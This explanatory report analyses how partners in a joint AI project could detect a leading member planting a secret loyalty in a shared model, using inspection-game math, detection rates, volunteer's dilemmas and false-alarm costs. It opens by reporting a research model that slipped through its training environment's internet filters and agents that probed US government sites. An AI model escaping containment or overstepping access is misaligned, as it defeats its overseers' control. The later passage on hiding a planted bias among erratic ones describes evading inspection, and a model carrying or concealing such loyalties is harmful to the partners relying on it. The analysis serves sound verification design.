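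OpenAI has accepted stops of this kind for its own reasons. On 25 September 2026 it announced that it had paused training of its latest models, and the pause lasted until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a research model that found a gap in the internet filters around its training environment on 20 September. At METR's rate, a six-day pause sets progress back by a factor of about 1.04.

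OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks that summer, and it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning would stay on hold for longer. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements OpenAI made after the first incident were insufficient. OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

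OpenAI, a leading developer, was willing to pause some of its most advanced training for nearly three weeks in total over one summer and autumn, about two thirds as long as a month-long inspection. But it did so after its own models had caused alarming incidents, and it could restart whenever it was satisfied. A government might be much less patient with foreign inspectors who had found nothing wrong. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, in the same week as OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

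Partners could keep the wait short by replaying parts of the training while the rest was still running, leaving only the final stage until the end. If they started only after training ended, they would need about 75 days to replay a tenth of the run on Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, and a release that waited for that replay to finish would lose a factor of 1.6.

Agreeing on what inspectors may report could take longer than the inspection. For one of METR's earlier reports, only a small group of its staff could discuss the companies' answers for months, until the companies decided what to remove. A two-month delay of this kind would set a project back by a factor of about 1.5. Members of a joint project could avoid most of the delay by agreeing on who may read what before training begins.

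The partners would also need a separate rule for urgent repairs. If someone found that the model was leaking secrets, no partner would want to keep using it for a month while inspectors examined the fix. The treaty could let the leading member install the repair at once and have inspectors examine it afterwards, with the previous version kept ready. Since the leading member could call any update urgent, partners might allow it only two or three such repairs a year.

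## How likely must detection be to deter a member?

A government can be deterred from tampering without being certain that its partners would catch it, as long as it expects to lose more than it gains on average. Game theorists have studied such decisions since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on weapons inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew from this work, which now also covers auditing and environmental monitoring.

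Avenhaus (2004) starts *Applications of Inspection Games* with the example of ticket inspectors in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. A passenger who never pays breaks even if inspectors check one trip in 20, and loses money if they check more often.

The arms control version works in much the same way. Let G be what the leading member gains if its tampering succeeds, L what it loses if its partners expose and punish it, and P the chance that they do. Its average return from tampering is (1 − P) × G − P × L, which is negative when P is greater than G/(G + L). P must therefore exceed one in five if L is four times G, and four in five if G is four times L, for the member to lose on average by tampering.

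L should be a net figure, because a government keeps whatever the tampering won it before its partners found out.

### Multiplying the chances

P is the chance that partners get access, multiplied by the chance that they detect the tampering if they have access, and by the chance that they act if they detect it. The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Access | Detection | Action | P | Tampering doesn't pay if L exceeds |
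|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 3.4 × G |
| Better tests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.5 × G |
| Firmer partners | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.5 × G |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.4 × G |

Doubling the chance that tests catch tampering raises P as much as doubling the chance that partners act on what they find. If partners act on only half of what they find, P can't exceed 0.5, even with perfect access and perfect tests.

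Whether the starting case is enough to deter the leading member depends on how much that member would gain by tampering. It might want a better deal on a gas field, which it values at 1, and stand to lose 5 in money, chips and goodwill if exposed. P then has to exceed 1/6, or 17%, so 23% is enough. But if a loyal model could give it lasting dominance over its partners, which it values at 100, the same punishment would deter it only if P exceeded 100/105, or 95%. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be over 98%. The best general tool in the AuditBench experiments succeeded 58% of the time.

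Harsher punishment would not make up for a low chance of detection, because partners can take away little more than they contribute. A government that had already achieved dominance might also be impossible to punish, so only detection before that point would help deter tampering.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a related example in which two rival powers agree to pause advanced AI development. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if they race. Cheating undetected gains a country 0.7 and getting caught loses it 1.5, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan chose these values for illustration and has no evidence for them.

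At that threshold, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. The threshold is enough to deter a government that calculates correctly, but not one that is reckless or underestimates its partners' inspectors. Under Gan's formula, cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

Gan also requires the response to be credible. In the example, a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own programme and only 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. A partner that had given up its own frontier models could not credibly make this threat, because it would have no programme to restart.

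Inspectors can deter cheating with a smaller penalty if they keep the timing of their checks secret. Avenhaus considers a cheater whose gains grow every day until an inspector catches it. A thorough inspection at the end of the year always catches the cheater, and one quick check during the year catches it half the time. Without the quick check, the penalty must exceed a full year's gains to deter cheating. With it, two thirds of a year's gains is enough if the cheater can see when the check takes place, and about 61% is enough if it can't. Inspectors of AI models have no year-end test that always catches tampering, so they would need larger penalties.

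Partners should also avoid setting a fixed number of inspections that the leading member can count. In the games that *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses, an inspector who commits to a random schedule deters violations only while inspections remain.

### What nuclear inspectors aim for

In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting missing nuclear material, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. By 2001 its safeguards glossary gave 90% as a "high" chance of detection and 20% as a "low" one. The agency now sets targets country by country, and its 2022 glossary uses 50% as an example for one type of check on fresh fuel.

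If P were at the IAEA's low level, a member would be deterred only if its loss from exposure were more than four times its possible gain. The high level would deter it even if the gain were almost nine times the loss. But the IAEA's figures cover only detection, and only by counting and measuring material. In the early 1980s, the agency had no way to calculate the overall chance of detection once cameras and seals were included. It was also short of inspectors' time, and in 1981 it carried out about 54% of the routine inspection work it had agreed with governments. It still largely met its goals for quantities of material at most of the sensitive plants.

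Partners in a joint AI project could use the agency's formula to decide how many items to check. If D of N items are bad and the inspectors accept a chance β of missing them all, they should check about N × (1 − β^(1/D)) items. If the leading member has tampered with 10 of 1,000 training segments, partners would have to replay 206 segments for a 90% chance of catching it, or 23 for a 20% chance. If it has tampered with only one, those numbers rise to 900 and 200.

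### Do more partners detect more?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls, and recognises a fault in a checked control 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of finding a given fault. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 69%.

This assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. But the auditor's method may miss a fifth of all faults however often it is repeated. Three audits would then find a given fault 63% of the time, and no number of audits could raise that above 80%.

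Allied inspectors would have the same problem if they all used the same tools. Suppose each partner working alone has a 20% chance of finding a secret loyalty. The table compares partners whose chances of finding one are independent with partners who share a tool that can't find half of all loyalties and finds each of the others 40% of the time.

| Number of partners inspecting | Independent methods | Same tool |
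|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% |
| 8 | 83% | 49% |

Eight partners using the same tool are less likely to detect tampering than four using independent methods. Real inspectors' methods would probably partly overlap, since they would read the same research and hire from the same few laboratories.

Partners that test their tools on models with planted loyalties could also measure how much the tools' findings overlap. Two tools that each find half of the planted loyalties will together find all of them if their findings don't overlap, but only half if they overlap completely. A mediocre tool that catches what the others miss may therefore be a better purchase than a second copy of the best one.

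### Who makes the accusation?

Partners who find tampering may each wait for another to accuse the leading member. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied groups in which everyone benefits if at least one member takes on a burden, but each would rather someone else did.

Suppose all the partners know about the tampering. Exposing it is worth 1 to each of them, and any partner that makes the accusation loses 0.3 in intelligence and goodwill. A partner that speaks gets 0.7 for certain. A partner that stays silent gets 1 if another partner speaks and 0 if none does. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others stay silent is 0.3. If the partners all behave alike and can't coordinate, each will stay silent just often enough to keep that chance at 0.3.

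With two partners, each stays silent 30% of the time, so the chance that neither speaks is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With eight, the chance that the other seven all stay silent must still be 30%. By the general formula in Diekmann (1993), each then stays silent with probability 0.3^(1/7), or about 84%, and the chance that nobody speaks is 0.3 × 0.84, or about 25%. A single partner that knew it was alone would always speak, because it would get 0.7 by speaking and nothing by staying silent.

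In this model, the risk that nobody speaks up keeps rising as the group grows, though it never exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit (Bergstrom 2012, *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*). But *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha 2020) finds that when people dislike not knowing the odds, large enough groups contain some members who always volunteer, so somebody is certain to act.

Allies may also behave worse than the model predicts. It assumes that every partner gains from exposing tampering, but the services that knew about Crypto AG's machines mostly gained from silence. If each partner would lose more by making an accusation than it would gain from exposure, none of them will speak up, however many there are.

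Sending every finding to all partners at once would prevent any one of them from hiding it, but all eight governments might then wait for another to make the accusation. A treaty could have partners take turns being responsible for accusations. It could also punish partners that fail to report what they know. An expected penalty of 0.2 for silence would reduce the chance that none of the eight spoke up from 25% to about 7%. With a penalty of 0.3 or more, speaking up would always be at least as good as staying silent.

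Automatic consequences would make it easier to accuse an ally. If a confirmed finding suspended the model without a vote, no minister would have to propose punishing Washington. If that reduced the burden of speaking up from 0.3 to 0.05, the chance that all eight partners would stay silent would be about 3%. Governments may resist such a rule. The IAEA observed in the early 1980s that they were very reluctant to specify in advance how they would punish a breach.

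Without these rules, extra partners raise the chance of detection but also the chance that partners stay silent about what they find. The next table combines the two effects, with a 0.9 chance of access. It assumes that any partner's finding reaches all the others before anyone decides whether to speak.

| | Two partners | Eight partners |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody speaks once all know | 91% | 75% |
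| P, with independent methods | 29% | 56% |
| P, with the same tool | 26% | 33% |

On these numbers, adding partners still improves safety, but going from two to eight adds only seven points if they share a tool.

### The price of false alarms

Inspectors will sometimes suspect a model that nobody has tampered with. Suppose one release in 100 contains a secret loyalty, and a test flags 90% of those releases but also 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 releases, it would catch 9 of the 10 tampered models and wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would contain a secret loyalty.

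Each additional inspector brings more false alarms. If eight partners test independently and each wrongly flags 5% of clean models, the chance that at least one flags a given clean model is 34%. A project that released monthly updates would face a false accusation about every three months, and its members would soon stop taking accusations seriously.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest governments suffer from them too. In Avenhaus's model, they raise the required P from G/(G + L) to (G + A × F)/(G + L), where A is the chance of a false alarm and F is the harm it does to the accused. In the gas field example, suppose G is 1, L is 5 and F is 2. A 34% chance of a false alarm then raises the required P from 17% to 28%, so the 23% in the starting case would no longer be enough.

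Partners could wait until two of them had independently raised the alarm. With eight partners, this would cut the risk of a false alarm on a clean model from 34% to about 6%. But if each partner had a 20% chance of finding a real loyalty, it would also cut their joint chance of finding it from 83% to 50%.

A second, more careful test of each suspicious model would lose less. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a proposed fleet of spacecraft that would check for nuclear warheads in orbit. The fleet would send a better-equipped inspector closer to anything suspicious, with a target of 90% detection and one false alarm in 1,000. If partners could reach the same accuracy with AI models, about 90% of their alarms would be correct in the example of 1,000 releases.

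Nuclear inspectors also follow up before they accuse anyone, which is why the IAEA expected its actual false alarm rate to be far below 5%. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency normally begins by asking the government concerned for an explanation. Partners in an AI project would do better to save a copy of the model and repeat the test with a different tool before asking for an explanation.

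Inspectors who trust the leading member might be tempted to skip inspections, because checking an honest government produces only false alarms. But if they stop, tampering becomes worthwhile again. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this problem by publicly committing to a policy that the other side believes it will follow. For a joint project, this could be a treaty obligation to inspect every version, with a published threshold for raising an alarm.

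The leading member might try to exploit a limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) finds that if inspectors must keep false alarms below 5%, the inspected country can choose an arrangement that forces them to set a higher threshold, making them less likely to detect missing fuel. The leading member could similarly leave many erratic biases in an AI model, some for and some against every member. Clean versions would then vary so much that partners would have to ignore small differences, including the one the leading member had planted. Partners could respond by refusing to approve any model that was too erratic to test, even if they did not suspect tampering.
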